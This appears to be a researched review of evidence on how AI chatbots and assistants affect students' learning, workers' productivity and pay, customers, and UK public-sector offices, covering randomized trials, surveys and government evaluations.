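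AI has done better where teachers built it into the lesson. In Sierra Leone, 1,423 students in grades 7 and 8 used Google's Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. They worked in pairs towards goals the teacher set, then discussed the work as a class. Walker and colleagues, who include a team from Google, report a gain of 0.258 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to the 60th percentile. As in Nigeria, students used the chatbot as part of the lesson, whereas the Tennessee students had to decide to ask for help. But students in Sierra Leone may also have had more to gain because their usual teaching was weaker, and the trials cannot distinguish between these explanations.

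Personalisation can help students without more conversation with a chatbot. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a five-month Python course for high school students in Taipei. Every student had the same tutor chatbot, and the only difference was whether software chose the next problem to suit the student or followed a fixed order. Walker and colleagues report that the tailored order raised scores on a final test taken without AI by 0.15 standard deviations.

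### What has happened outside the trials

None of the 52 papers shows whether AI has changed results across a whole school system. Such a change would be hard to identify because chatbots reached students almost everywhere soon after ChatGPT launched in late 2022, when schools were still recovering from the pandemic. That leaves no obvious group of similar schools without chatbots for comparison.

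The nearest evidence, from the online mathematics platform ALEKS, is discouraging. Researchers analysed 3.2 million interactions by American students from grade 5 to college, comparing text problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are harder to copy. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on text problems when unsupervised. On supervised questions, the odds of a correct answer to a text problem then fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. At that rate, a question that 80% of students would otherwise get right would be answered correctly by about 75%. The study did not assign anyone to use a chatbot, but the pattern is what the crutch explanation predicts.

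Two other studies without random assignment looked at sixth-graders who used Coursemojo, an AI tool that questions students about their reading and comments on their writing. These sixth-graders scored about eight points higher than students with ordinary lessons on Tennessee's state English test, and 10.5 points higher on Texas's. The Texas group did no better on a separate test. Both studies covered only about a dozen schools, and schools that adopt a new tool may differ from those that do not.

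### The limits in New York City and Los Angeles

The two largest US school districts announced limits on students' use of generative AI in September 2026. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). Other districts restrict AI for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of its answers. An official in one told LA School Report that the district was trying to limit screen time and wanted human teachers to give struggling students extra help.

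The trials give some support to the limits. The Turkish exam results and the ALEKS data both suggest that students learn less when they can get answers whenever they like. Schools also cannot rely on students to notice the problem, because students often rate AI as helpful when it has not improved their learning. In American middle schools, the benefits lost under a ban look small so far.

Better models are unlikely to weaken this case. The Turkish trial used a chatbot from 2023. A newer one would solve more of the practice problems correctly, so students could be even more tempted to rely on it.

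The main argument against the limits is that the harm came from one way of using AI. Safeguards removed most of the harm in Turkey, and teacher-led programs produced gains in Nigeria and Sierra Leone. A general ban stops those uses too, and does little about homework, where students are least supervised. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* reports that 54% of middle and high school students in a 2025 survey by the research organisation RAND said they used AI for school. A ban that keeps supervised AI out of the classroom but leaves ChatGPT on students' phones may remove the more useful of the two.

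The strength of these arguments depends on students' age. Langreo (2026) reports in *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning* that the effects can depend on a child's age and the skills they are developing. Almost none of the studies that Walker and colleagues accepted tested AI use by students below grade 6. New York's limit on elementary schools is therefore a reasonable precaution, since no good evidence shows that young children would miss out. The case is weaker for high schools, where trials have found both harm from unrestricted chatbots and better results with safeguards. A rule that allows AI only in activities set up by a teacher would fit that evidence better than a moratorium.

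Such a rule is harder to enforce than a ban, and nobody has tested either across a district. The two cities could now provide that evidence by comparing their students' supervised exam scores before and after September 2026 with those in similar cities that did not restrict AI.

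## Experiments and surveys in workplaces

When AI helps an employee finish a job sooner, the employee may get higher pay or an easier day, but the gain may also go to the employer as more output or a smaller wage bill, or to customers as lower prices or quicker answers. Most workplace studies measure only the employee's time or output. The best evidence on how customers are affected comes from support chats and online shopping.

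### Customer support chats

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied a large company that sells business software to small American firms. Customers get help by text chat from support agents, usually in the Philippines, and a chat takes about 40 minutes. In late 2020 the company began giving agents a tool that used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to suggest replies and find technical documents. Agents could edit or ignore the suggestions.

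The company introduced the tool in stages because only two people ran the training sessions and the budget covered a limited number of users. This let the researchers compare agents who had the tool with agents who did not, adjusting for each agent's earlier performance and experience. Managers chose who went first, so the design is weaker than a randomized trial. A small randomized pilot gave similar results, although the researchers could not tell which agents had been in its comparison group.

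Agents with the tool resolved 15% more issues per hour. The gain was 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents, and those with two months' experience who had the tool did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled agents sped up only a little, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. When an outage cut off the suggestions, agents still worked faster than they had before getting the tool, so some of the gain was lasting.

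The employer gained most clearly, since it could handle the same number of problems with about 12% fewer hours of work. The agents' gains are less certain. Managers thought some agents had earned larger bonuses, but said companies often raise their targets when too many agents meet them. The study had no pay records. New agents with the tool were less likely to quit, though the company may have given it to people it expected to stay.

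*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more recent experiment, run with the Chinese company Alibaba, that provides evidence on customers. Alibaba randomly assigned 5,940 recently hired support agents on its shopping site Taobao to work with or without an AI assistant. For four weeks in early 2024, the assistant suggested a diagnosis and a solution for problems such as refunds and late deliveries.

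| Effect on customers | Software company, 2020–21 | Taobao, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a chat | 3.7 minutes shorter, from 43 | 1.1% shorter, or about 5 seconds |
| Satisfaction | No change in survey scores | Up 0.04 on a five-point scale |
| Signs of frustration | About 25% fewer requests for a manager, from 6% of chats | Low ratings down 1.2 percentage points, from 35% |
| Problem solved | No clear change | No change in repeat contacts within three days |

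Customers of both companies had quicker and slightly more pleasant conversations, but their problems were about as likely to be solved. The effects at Taobao were small partly because agents used the assistant's suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using the suggestions shortened a chat by about 4%, or 19 seconds, and raised its rating by 0.18 points. Customers in those chats were still just as likely to come back with the same problem.

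Customers of Taobao's top fifth of agents got worse service when those agents had the assistant. They gave lower ratings and returned more often with the same problem. Taobao agents handle two or three chats at once, and the top agents who used the assistant spent longer in other chats before replying. The results support giving the assistant mainly to weaker agents, but Alibaba launched it for all agents the day after the experiment ended.

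The wait for an agent may matter more to customers than the chat itself, but neither study reports how long it was. A company that needs 12% fewer hours can keep its staff and answer customers sooner, or cut staff and leave the wait unchanged.

### Online shopping

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomized experiments at a large cross-border retail platform. Between September 2023 and June 2024, the company added generative AI to seven parts of its business and compared each with its usual practice. The researchers had detailed sales data for five of the experiments.

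| What the AI did | Usual practice | Change in sales | Change in share of shoppers who bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered questions before a purchase | Automatic message saying no help was available | +16.3% | +21.7% |
| Interpreted searches in Arabic, Japanese and Polish | Basic translation | +2.9% | +1.2% |
| Wrote product descriptions | Human descriptions, or none | +2.1% | +1.3% |
| Wrote marketing messages for phones | Messages from staff | +1.6%* | +3.0% |
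| Rewrote titles for Google advertisements | Sellers' own titles | −4.5%* | −2.3%* |

\* Chance could explain the difference. For advertisements, the last column is the share of products that sold.

These are relative changes, so the chatbot raised the share of its users who bought something from about 6.0% to 7.3%. It had the largest effect partly because customers without it got no help. In further tests it sold about as much as human agents. Human agents working with AI sold 11.5% more than human agents alone, though the evidence for that gain is weaker.

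Fang and colleagues estimate that the four uses with higher sales add up to about $5 in extra spending per consumer a year, which goes to the platform and its sellers. A shopper gains only the difference between what a product is worth to them and its price. Someone who pays $5 for a cable worth $7 to them is $2 better off, while someone whom a message persuades to buy an unwanted cable is worse off. The sales total also does not account for purchases that shoppers would otherwise have made elsewhere.

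The evidence suggests that most of the extra buyers were satisfied. Returns fell by 3.9% with AI descriptions and by 11.4% with AI marketing messages, and ratings did not get worse. New and infrequent shoppers responded most, which is consistent with the AI helping people who found the site hard to use. But the study could not separate the effect of better information from that of better persuasion.

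One of the seven uses shows how AI can help a company at its customers' expense. When buyers dispute a card payment, the seller can contest the claim, but sellers on this platform ignored more than half of such disputes. An AI agent that prepared the seller's defence raised the success rate by 15%. That is fair if the claims were false, but some honest buyers may have lost refunds because the seller argued better. The platform's analysts reported only how often the defence succeeded.

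### Programmers, before and after 2025

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known trial of AI at work in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), according to Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Yet the programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, according to Dubach (2026). Fortune reported that the result surprised the researchers too.

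The slowdown was measured with the AI tools of early 2025. In August 2025 METR began a follow-up with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time (95% interval: 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, but the true gain was probably larger than these estimates because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others refused to join, though METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 may also have been a reason.

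Suppose a programmer has ten tasks, and AI would halve the time for three of them and make no difference to the other seven. If the programmer enters only those seven, the trial finds no gain. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the same data, supports this explanation. It estimates a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on the tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

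Programmers had also begun to run several AI agents at once and do other work while they waited, which made the time spent on one task hard to define. Some wrote more tests or documentation when they used AI, so the finished work differed from what they produced without it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed programmers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer reliably measure by how much.

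METR has since run a pilot in which everyone did the same task. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the pilot compares two AI models, it does not show how much faster people are with AI than without it. It does show that results from early 2025 are a poor guide to programming with current tools.

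Faster programming could benefit a great many people, because open-source software is close to a public good in the strict sense. METR measured programmers' time but did not check whether users got fixes or new features sooner. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a study in which programmers with AI wrote much more code, but their releases of new software did not increase as much. One explanation is that writing code is only part of producing software. Dubach puts it at 25% to 35% of the work, so by Amdahl's formula, doubling its speed would make the whole process only about 14% to 21% faster. Somebody still has to decide what to build, then review, test and release it.

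### Chatbots and pay in Denmark

Programmers who finish sooner might expect to earn more. Denmark's government keeps monthly records of every employee's pay and hours, which makes this possible to check. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that chatbots are likely to affect, including accountants, teachers, journalists and software developers. They linked the answers to those records and compared how pay and hours had changed for users and non-users since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

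By December 2024, chatbot users' earnings and recorded hours had changed no differently from non-users'. The confidence intervals rule out an average effect larger than 2%. The researchers found no effect even among people who used chatbots daily or reported large benefits. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not hire or pay differently from others.

An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), estimated an average time saving of 3%. A proportional rise in pay would have shown up in the records, so workers did not receive the whole gain as wages, though they may have received part of it. The study had company accounts only up to 2022, so it could not show whether employers became more profitable.

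About 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they spent it on extra breaks or leisure. Some of these tasks exist only because of AI. Of the new AI-related tasks that workers described, 35% involved checking the AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported new work, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of AI.

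Chatbot users were somewhat more likely to change occupation, and the pay of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than that of other employed people. There were too few of them to raise average pay, and people often change occupation for better pay whether or not they use a chatbot.

By contrast, *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports that earnings rose in occupations more exposed to language models, with little effect on unemployment. It compares whole occupations, though, so other changes in demand for those jobs could explain the rise. The Danish study compares users and non-users within the same occupations, so it is the better test of whether using a chatbot raises pay. However, its records end before the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, and employers would find it harder to withhold a gain larger than 3% from workers.

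### Spare time in South Korea

Employers in Denmark may have received extra work at no extra cost, but a South Korean survey suggests that employees there kept some of the gain as rest. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 workers for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025. People who had used generative AI for work in the previous week reported a 3.8% cut in working time, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week, though about half of them saved little or no time. Across the whole workforce, including people who did not use AI, the cut was 1.4%.

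The survey also asked users to rate their current output, taking their output before AI as 100. The correlation between time saved and change in output was practically zero (0.008), so people who saved a lot of time were no more likely to have increased their output than people who saved none. More than a third of users said their output had fallen, and about 40% of those blamed their own inexperience with AI.

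Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gain mainly as on-the-job leisure, meaning time at work when they are not working. Its share of users' time rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week. Users reported saving an hour and a half a week, so leisure probably explains only part of the missing output.

Imprecise answers probably explain some of the rest. Few people can say exactly how much time they saved or how much more they produced, and random errors in both answers hide a real relationship:

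observed correlation = true correlation × √(a × b)

Here a and b are the reliabilities of the two answers, meaning the share of the variation in each answer that reflects real differences between people. If both were 0.25, a true correlation of 0.4 would show up as only 0.1. The Korean figure is so close to zero that measurement error alone is unlikely to account for it, but a modest link is still possible.

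The Danish and Korean studies disagree about how workers used the time they saved, possibly because their methods differed. The Danish survey asked people directly what they did with the time, and employees may hesitate to admit to longer breaks. In the Korean study, Suh and Oh compared the hours people spent at work with the hours they said they actually worked.

### Who reports saving time, and whether to believe them

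The largest recent survey found that the time workers save with AI is very unevenly distributed. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) uses Northeastern University's survey of 38,375 American adults, including 20,275 workers, from the summer of 2026. A third of workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour a week or more. The 9% who said it saved them eight hours or more accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

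Better-off workers were more likely to report saving time. Among those with a graduate degree, 59% reported saving at least an hour a week, compared with 20% of those whose education ended with high school. The figures were 54% in households earning $100,000 or more and 19% in those earning under $50,000. In the customer-support study, the least skilled workers gained most, but everyone there did the same job with the same tool. Across the whole workforce, the people who save time mostly have jobs that suit AI. Three-quarters of workers in information and technology reported saving at least an hour a week, compared with a fifth in hospitality.

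These figures are self-reported estimates from an online panel of volunteers, weighted to resemble the population. A few exaggerated answers can make time savings look more concentrated than they are. Suppose 9 workers in 100 each report saving 10 hours, 24 each report saving 3 hours and the rest report none. Those 9 account for 56% of the reported savings. If they had actually saved only 5 hours each, their share would be 38%.

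In spring 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers and looked closely at seven who said, on two or more questions, that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable (METR 2026). It could examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

One reason self-reports of time saved by AI go wrong is that people have to guess how long the job would have taken without it. The programmers in METR's first trial guessed badly even just after finishing, and doctors who used AI scribes also overestimated their savings.

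People may also count as saved time they would never have spent. Suppose an analyst uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour that would have taken ten by hand. The analyst may report saving nine hours, but without AI would not have made the chart at all. The gain is the value of the chart minus the hour it took. METR's respondents said AI made them three times as fast, but estimated that it made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question.

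Self-reports still have some value. The same people may exaggerate by a similar amount each year, in which case a rising average would show progress. METR also warns against attributing the whole gap between surveys and experiments to exaggeration, because most of the experiments tested older tools. Some of the people who now report large savings are probably right.

### Is free time at work a benefit?

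Suh and Oh argue that official statistics understate AI's value because an easier working day does not count as output. An employee who produces the same amount for the same pay but finishes the day less tired is better off. In their survey, users who saved more time reported a larger rise in job satisfaction, even after the researchers controlled for changes in output. The rise was small, about 0.15 points on a scale from −5 to 5 for a typical time saving of 3.8%.

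Programmers appear to value AI far more highly. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. The question was hypothetical, and METR considers the answers weak evidence. More convincing evidence comes from METR's follow-up trial, in which some programmers turned down paid work because it meant doing half their tasks without AI.

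Employers can take back this benefit by expecting more from workers. In a survey by Lazer and colleagues, 66% of workers who said almost everyone at their workplace used AI also said their employer had expected more from them since AI became available, compared with 25% of those who said only a few people used it. This does not prove that AI raised expectations, because demanding employers may also push AI hardest. But it fits the warning from managers in the customer-support study that targets rise when too many agents meet them.

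Free time for employees also doesn't directly benefit customers, who still pay the same price for the same service. Rested employees may treat customers better, but neither the Danish nor the Korean survey included customers.

### Why there is so little evidence on prices

None of these studies shows that AI lowered prices. The customer-support studies did not measure prices, and the retail experiments kept them the same with and without AI. The direct evidence that customers benefited is limited to shorter chats, slightly better ratings, fewer requests for a manager and, for some, easier shopping.

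Workplace trials are usually designed in a way that makes an effect on prices almost impossible to detect. A company that gives AI to half its agents still charges all its customers the same, so comparing the two groups cannot reveal a price cut. Researchers would need to randomize whole companies or track prices at many companies that adopted AI at different times. Linking the Danish records to employers' prices would be a good start.

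Customers might not notice even if a company passed on all its savings from AI. If support makes up 5% of a software company's costs and AI cuts the cost of support by 12%, total costs fall by 0.6%. A customer paying $50 a month would save 30 cents, less than an ordinary annual price rise. For a noticeable price cut, AI would have to reduce a much larger share of the company's costs.

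## Evaluations of AI in government offices

When AI makes a tax or planning office more efficient, people gain only if they get quicker replies or better decisions, or pay less tax for the same service, because most public services have no price that could fall. The UK government has published several evaluations of AI assistants for its own office staff, but these measured officials' time and job satisfaction far more closely than effects on the public.

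### Twenty-six minutes a day

The paid version of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, uses general-purpose models to draft text, summarise meetings and search the user's files within programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports a trial in which 20,000 employees of 12 public bodies, including the tax authority and the Home Office, had licences from 30 September to 31 December 2024.

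Near the end of the Government Digital Service's Copilot trial, 7,115 users answered a survey about how much time the tool saved them on an average day. The options ranged from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The service took the midpoint of each range, counted the top answer as 60 minutes, and calculated an average saving of 26 minutes a day, which it estimated would add up to 13 days over a full working year. About 17% of users noticed no clear saving.

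The trial had no comparison group, and nobody timed the work. The survey gave people no way to report that Copilot had slowed them down. The people who answered were probably keener users than the rest. Only 2% of them had not used Copilot at all, whereas around a fifth of licence holders did not use it in a typical month. Two-thirds of licence holders did not reply. On the extreme assumption that none of them saved any time, the average saving falls to about 9 minutes a day.

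About 82% of staff said they would not want to go back to working without the tool, and people with dyslexia or dyspraxia described it as a great help with writing.

### A closer look at one department

The Department for Business and Trade took part in the same trial and also ran its own study, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The department gave about 70% of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and about 30% to randomly chosen staff. In November 2024 it asked them all to keep a diary for a week, listing each task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The analysts had 300 diaries, 82% of them from volunteers.

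The analysts then made two corrections that the cross-government survey lacked. They counted time as lost if someone threw away what Copilot produced, or did a task only because Copilot was available. This cut the estimated saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and turned a 1.5-hour saving on generating images into a half-hour loss. Across all tasks, the corrections removed more than half of the reported saving. The remaining saving was about two hours per person over the week, or roughly 25 minutes a working day, which is close to the cross-government figure. Both estimates still depend on guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI.

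To check those guesses, the department watched six Copilot users and five non-users do short set tasks. An analyst who did not know which people had used Copilot scored the results out of 5.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
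| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

With only 11 people across four tasks, one unusually skilled person could change the result in any row. The data analysis result is still a reason for caution about the diaries, because users had reported saving time on that kind of work, while the people observed doing it were slower and less accurate. The general-purpose models behind such tools have become much better at spreadsheets and slides since 2024, so repeating the test might produce better results.

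The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, and non-users who worked alongside the participants had noticed no improvement. This is weak evidence against a gain, because the department asked only a handful of non-users and collected little data on productivity, which was not a main aim of the study. Licence holders also used Copilot only about once per working day on average. Even if the diaries are right, the saving is about 5% of a working day, which a colleague could easily miss. Some users said they spent the time on policy work, and others took a training course or a lunchtime walk.

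### The 2026 follow-ups

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP, 2026), which handles benefits and pensions, surveyed 1,716 Copilot licence holders and 2,535 colleagues without a licence, chosen to match them in grade and business area. It asked both groups how long they spent on eight routine tasks. After adjusting for age, job, grade and enthusiasm for AI, the department estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. Users also rated their job satisfaction about half a point higher on a seven-point scale.

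This is the strongest design of the three, but it is much weaker than a randomized trial. Staff got licences first-come, first-served or because a manager or colleague nominated them, and nobody measured their work beforehand. Some people in the comparison group may also have used AI. Hill (2026), in *Why we need a Scaling State*, cites a 2025 survey of 1,265 civil servants in which 30% used AI at work, and 59% of those sometimes used tools their department had not provided.

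The 19-minute figure is also hard to interpret. The department reports savings of 26 minutes on searching for information and 25 minutes on emails, so if 19 minutes is the total for all eight tasks, Copilot must have added time on some of the others. If it is the average per task, the total would be about two and a half hours a day, yet only 30% of users thought they had saved even one hour.

In September 2026 the government published another evaluation, the Department for Business and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026). Redbox was the government's own AI assistant for summarising policy documents and preparing briefings. The trial had ended in March 2025, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had closed its Redbox pilot by May 2026, so officials decided the tool's future before the public could read how well it had worked.

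### From minutes to pounds

Headline savings usually come from multiplying the minutes saved by pay. The calculation below starts with the 26 minutes from the cross-government trial. It uses figures from the Tony Blair Institute's *The potential impact of AI on the public sector workforce*, which puts the UK public sector's wage bill at £240 billion in 2022–23 for the equivalent of 5 million full-time staff, or £48,000 each. I assume a working year of 225 days of 7.5 hours.

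| Step | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved per official per day | 26 minutes | The estimates are right, and those who did not reply saved just as much |
| Time saved per year | 97.5 hours, or 5.8% of working time | The saving continues every working day |
| Value per official | About £2,800 | An hour saved is worth an hour's average pay |
| Value for 20,000 licence holders | About £55 million | All of the time goes into useful work, and the software is free |
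| Value for 5 million public employees | About £14 billion | Nurses, teachers and police officers save as much as office staff |

If people who did not reply saved no time, half of the saved time went into useful work, and a licence cost £250 a year, the 20,000 licences would instead be worth about £5 million a year, less than a tenth of the £55 million.

There is still a good case for buying the software. An official who costs £48,000 a year costs about £28 an hour, so two and a half more minutes of useful work a day would cover a £250 licence. The case is weaker if training, security checks and technical support cost much more than the licence.

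These savings do not automatically reduce a department's budget, because the government pays the same salaries whether or not officials finish early. The 26 minutes save money only if a department employs fewer people or spends less on overtime and contractors, and they improve services only if managers put the time to use. In *AI and productivity*, Allas calls this loss of value between saved time and final results a "ladder of leakage", and notes that organisations tend to stick to their existing budgets instead of moving resources to where they would do more good. In DWP's survey, 89% of users who saved time said they spent it on other work, but the department did not measure what that work achieved.

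### The Ada Lovelace Institute's critique

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, published a briefing in May 2026 on how to judge such claims. Its associate director explains the argument in *Measuring up* (Parker, 2026). The main complaint is that studies measure time or cost but don't show whether services got better or fairer. Parker gives the example of social workers who use AI to write up their meetings. They hoped to spend the time saved with the people they help, but some managers implied that they might get more cases instead. That could raise measured output but make the service worse if social workers burn out or have less time to check their work.

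Another weakness is that estimates rarely include a system's lifetime cost or what else the money could have bought, according to *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* (Markson, 2026). For instance, the Department for Business and Trade left value for money out of its report because it was still assessing it.

Parker also criticises the methods. Some studies, including the cross-government survey, have people estimate how much time they saved but don't let them answer that a task took longer. Others use an AI model to judge which parts of a job AI could do, often without consulting anyone who does the job. The institute warns that civil servants now have tools that automate these estimates, which would spread the same errors more widely.

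The last complaint is that AI companies shape much of the research. Public First's *Generative AI could save UK’s public sector up to £38 billion*, for example, presents an annual saving that the consultancy estimated for Google Cloud, using its own model and a poll of 415 public administration workers. Google sells the kind of service that would produce the saving, so readers should expect the sponsored figure to be at the high end, though that does not make it wrong. The complaint applies less to the Copilot trials, since the departments ran the surveys themselves, although the usage figures came from Microsoft's dashboard.

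Parker describes the evidence as mixed and says the institute's own small study of social workers gave some grounds for optimism, so the critique does not show that AI wastes officials' time. Its strongest point is that a few minutes of self-reported savings are enough to justify a cheap pilot, but ministers need much better evidence before they plan billions of pounds of spending around such savings.

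### The £45 billion estimate

The government's largest estimate comes from the analysis behind DSIT's *State of digital government review* (2025), which put the possible gains from digital technology across the public sector at up to £45 billion a year. Up to £36 billion of this would come from simplifying and automating the way services work. The most generous Copilot calculation, which includes all 5 million public employees, comes to less than a third of the £45 billion.

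Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told MPs that most government spending goes on salaries and infrastructure, so savings on this scale would require "pretty meaningful headcount reductions" or cuts to capital spending, Fudzilla reported. In June 2026 a committee of MPs listed hype among the barriers to digital government and called the £45 billion claim unsupported, according to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *Rewiring the state* (2026). The chair of the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee complained in a letter that the government's digital roadmap lacked detail on how and when the gains would arrive (House of Commons, 2026).

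Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government to a question in May, called the £45 billion figure "an estimate of opportunity, rather than a forecast or committed saving" (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2026). A year earlier, when an MP asked why the figure was missing from the government's spending plans, the Treasury described it as a long-term estimate of potential benefits (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025).

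That is a fair defence of the analysts, because an estimate of what is possible helps a government decide where to look even if it doesn't come true. But accepting it means accepting most of the critics' point, since a figure that the Treasury leaves out of its plans cannot show that the public has gained anything.

The best argument for the estimates is that a chat assistant is a small part of what AI could do in government. Officials in the trials did the same jobs in the same way, only a little faster. Larger savings would come from redesigning whole processes, as economic theory suggests. Bolton and Ainsley (2026), in *Government may need to rethink its search area in the hunt*, expect most of these savings in back-office work and argue that automating contact with citizens brings less improvement than departments expect. They work for Baringa, a consultancy that advises public bodies,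 so they have a commercial interest in the question.

### What has reached the public

None of the three Copilot evaluations measured outcomes for citizens. DWP's trial left out frontline staff, such as those in Jobcentres, where unemployed people go for help, so it could hardly have measured these outcomes. Evidence of how AI affects the public has to come from tools built for particular services, and most comparisons for those tools are weak.

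| Service | Reported result | Who measured it | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work licences, Wisconsin | 35% more licences issued over two years | State figures that the Beeck Center cites | Earlier two-year periods |
| Advice on food benefits, California | 21 points more correct answers from caseworkers | Academic researchers | A randomized group without suggestions |
| Adult social care, one council | 44% less administrative time and a backlog starting to fall | The council | No separate comparison group |
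| Probation meetings, UK | More than 150,000 meetings summarised | The government | None |

The council's claim, repeated by the University of Cambridge, is the only one from the UK about waiting. As in Wisconsin, something other than AI could explain the improvement. The probation figure, from the Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026), measures how often staff used the tool. A better test would be whether officers spent more time with the people they supervise, and whether fewer of those people reoffended.

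Planning is a promising use of AI, but there are no results for residents yet. In England, many councils still keep old planning rules on paper maps. Extract, a government-built tool, turns these into digital map data to speed up housing and planning decisions, according to the California Department of Technology's *The United Kingdom is building AI for the public good* (2026). Faster conversion is a process measure. To show a benefit, the government would have to compare decision times in councils that use Extract with those in similar councils that do not, and check how many decisions inspectors overturn on appeal.

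Tax and benefits helplines would be easier to study because call centres already record waiting times and repeat calls. In the studies of private support chats, customers were no more likely to get their problem solved with AI, which suggests that callers would gain mainly from shorter waits.

The British government has already scaled back its ambitions. In 2026 DSIT closed several pilots, including Redbox and Caddy (a chatbot for advisers at the charity Citizens Advice), but kept Extract and a tool that analyses replies to public consultations. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reports that the minister, Ian Murray, considered the pilots successful but thought newer products on the market had overtaken several of them. The Government Digital Service's review is more critical of the wider programme. It found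 that teams struggled to show value early on, had problems with data and procurement, and often duplicated work already under way in another department. It recommends fewer, larger projects, which will be easier to evaluate properly.

### Catching fraud and finding people who miss out

The Beeck Center examined the US federal government's 2025 inventory of AI uses and found many tools for detecting fraud but few that make benefits easier to claim. Yet it estimates that eligible Americans fail to claim more than $140 billion in benefits a year. If AI helped people claim 1% of that, households would receive more than $1.4 billion a year.

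Budgets probably explain much of the imbalance. An agency that stops a fraudulent payment can report a saving, while one that helps a family claim the benefits it is owed spends more money. If success is measured by savings, helping the family counts as a failure, even though it does more for the people the program is meant to serve. Fraud detection benefits taxpayers, but only if the system accuses the right people.

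From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used an automated system to decide which unemployment claimants had committed fraud. When the state's unemployment agency later reviewed 22,427 of those decisions, it found that about 93% were wrong. The system was older and simpler than today's AI, so its error rate can't be used to judge current models. But the agency's method of having people re-examine individual decisions and count the mistakes is a good way to check any system. An office could do this every month with a random sample that includes people the system turned down as well as those it accused.

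### When AI makes more work for the office

The diaries at the Department for Business and Trade showed that AI can add work, because staff made images and presentations they would otherwise have skipped. Some Copilot users at the Department for Work and Pensions said that checking its output took so long that they would have been better off doing the task by hand.

Members of the public have the same tools. Anyone can now write a long complaint or planning objection in minutes, while an official still has to read it and respond to the points that matter. The effect on a queue is simple to work out. If AI cuts the time an office spends on each letter by a share t, the total workload still rises once the number of letters grows by more than:

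t / (1 − t)

If AI cuts the time spent on each letter by 20%, a 25% increase in letters cancels the saving. An office that received 1,000 complaint letters a month and spent an hour on each would need 800 hours after the cut. If complaints rose by 30%, it would need 1,040 hours, more than before it had AI. Scientific publishers face a similar problem with a rush of new papers.

Errors in AI-written documents take up more time than length does, because somebody has to find them. In 2025 the High Court in London considered a homeless man's claim against Haringey Council. The claim cited five court cases that did not exist. The judges concluded that his barrister had either included them deliberately or used generative AI, which the barrister denied. The council's lawyers had to search for the judgments and then ask where they came from. One case is not enough to tell how common the problem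 is, but a council that spends part of its legal budget on invented cases has less money for everything else.

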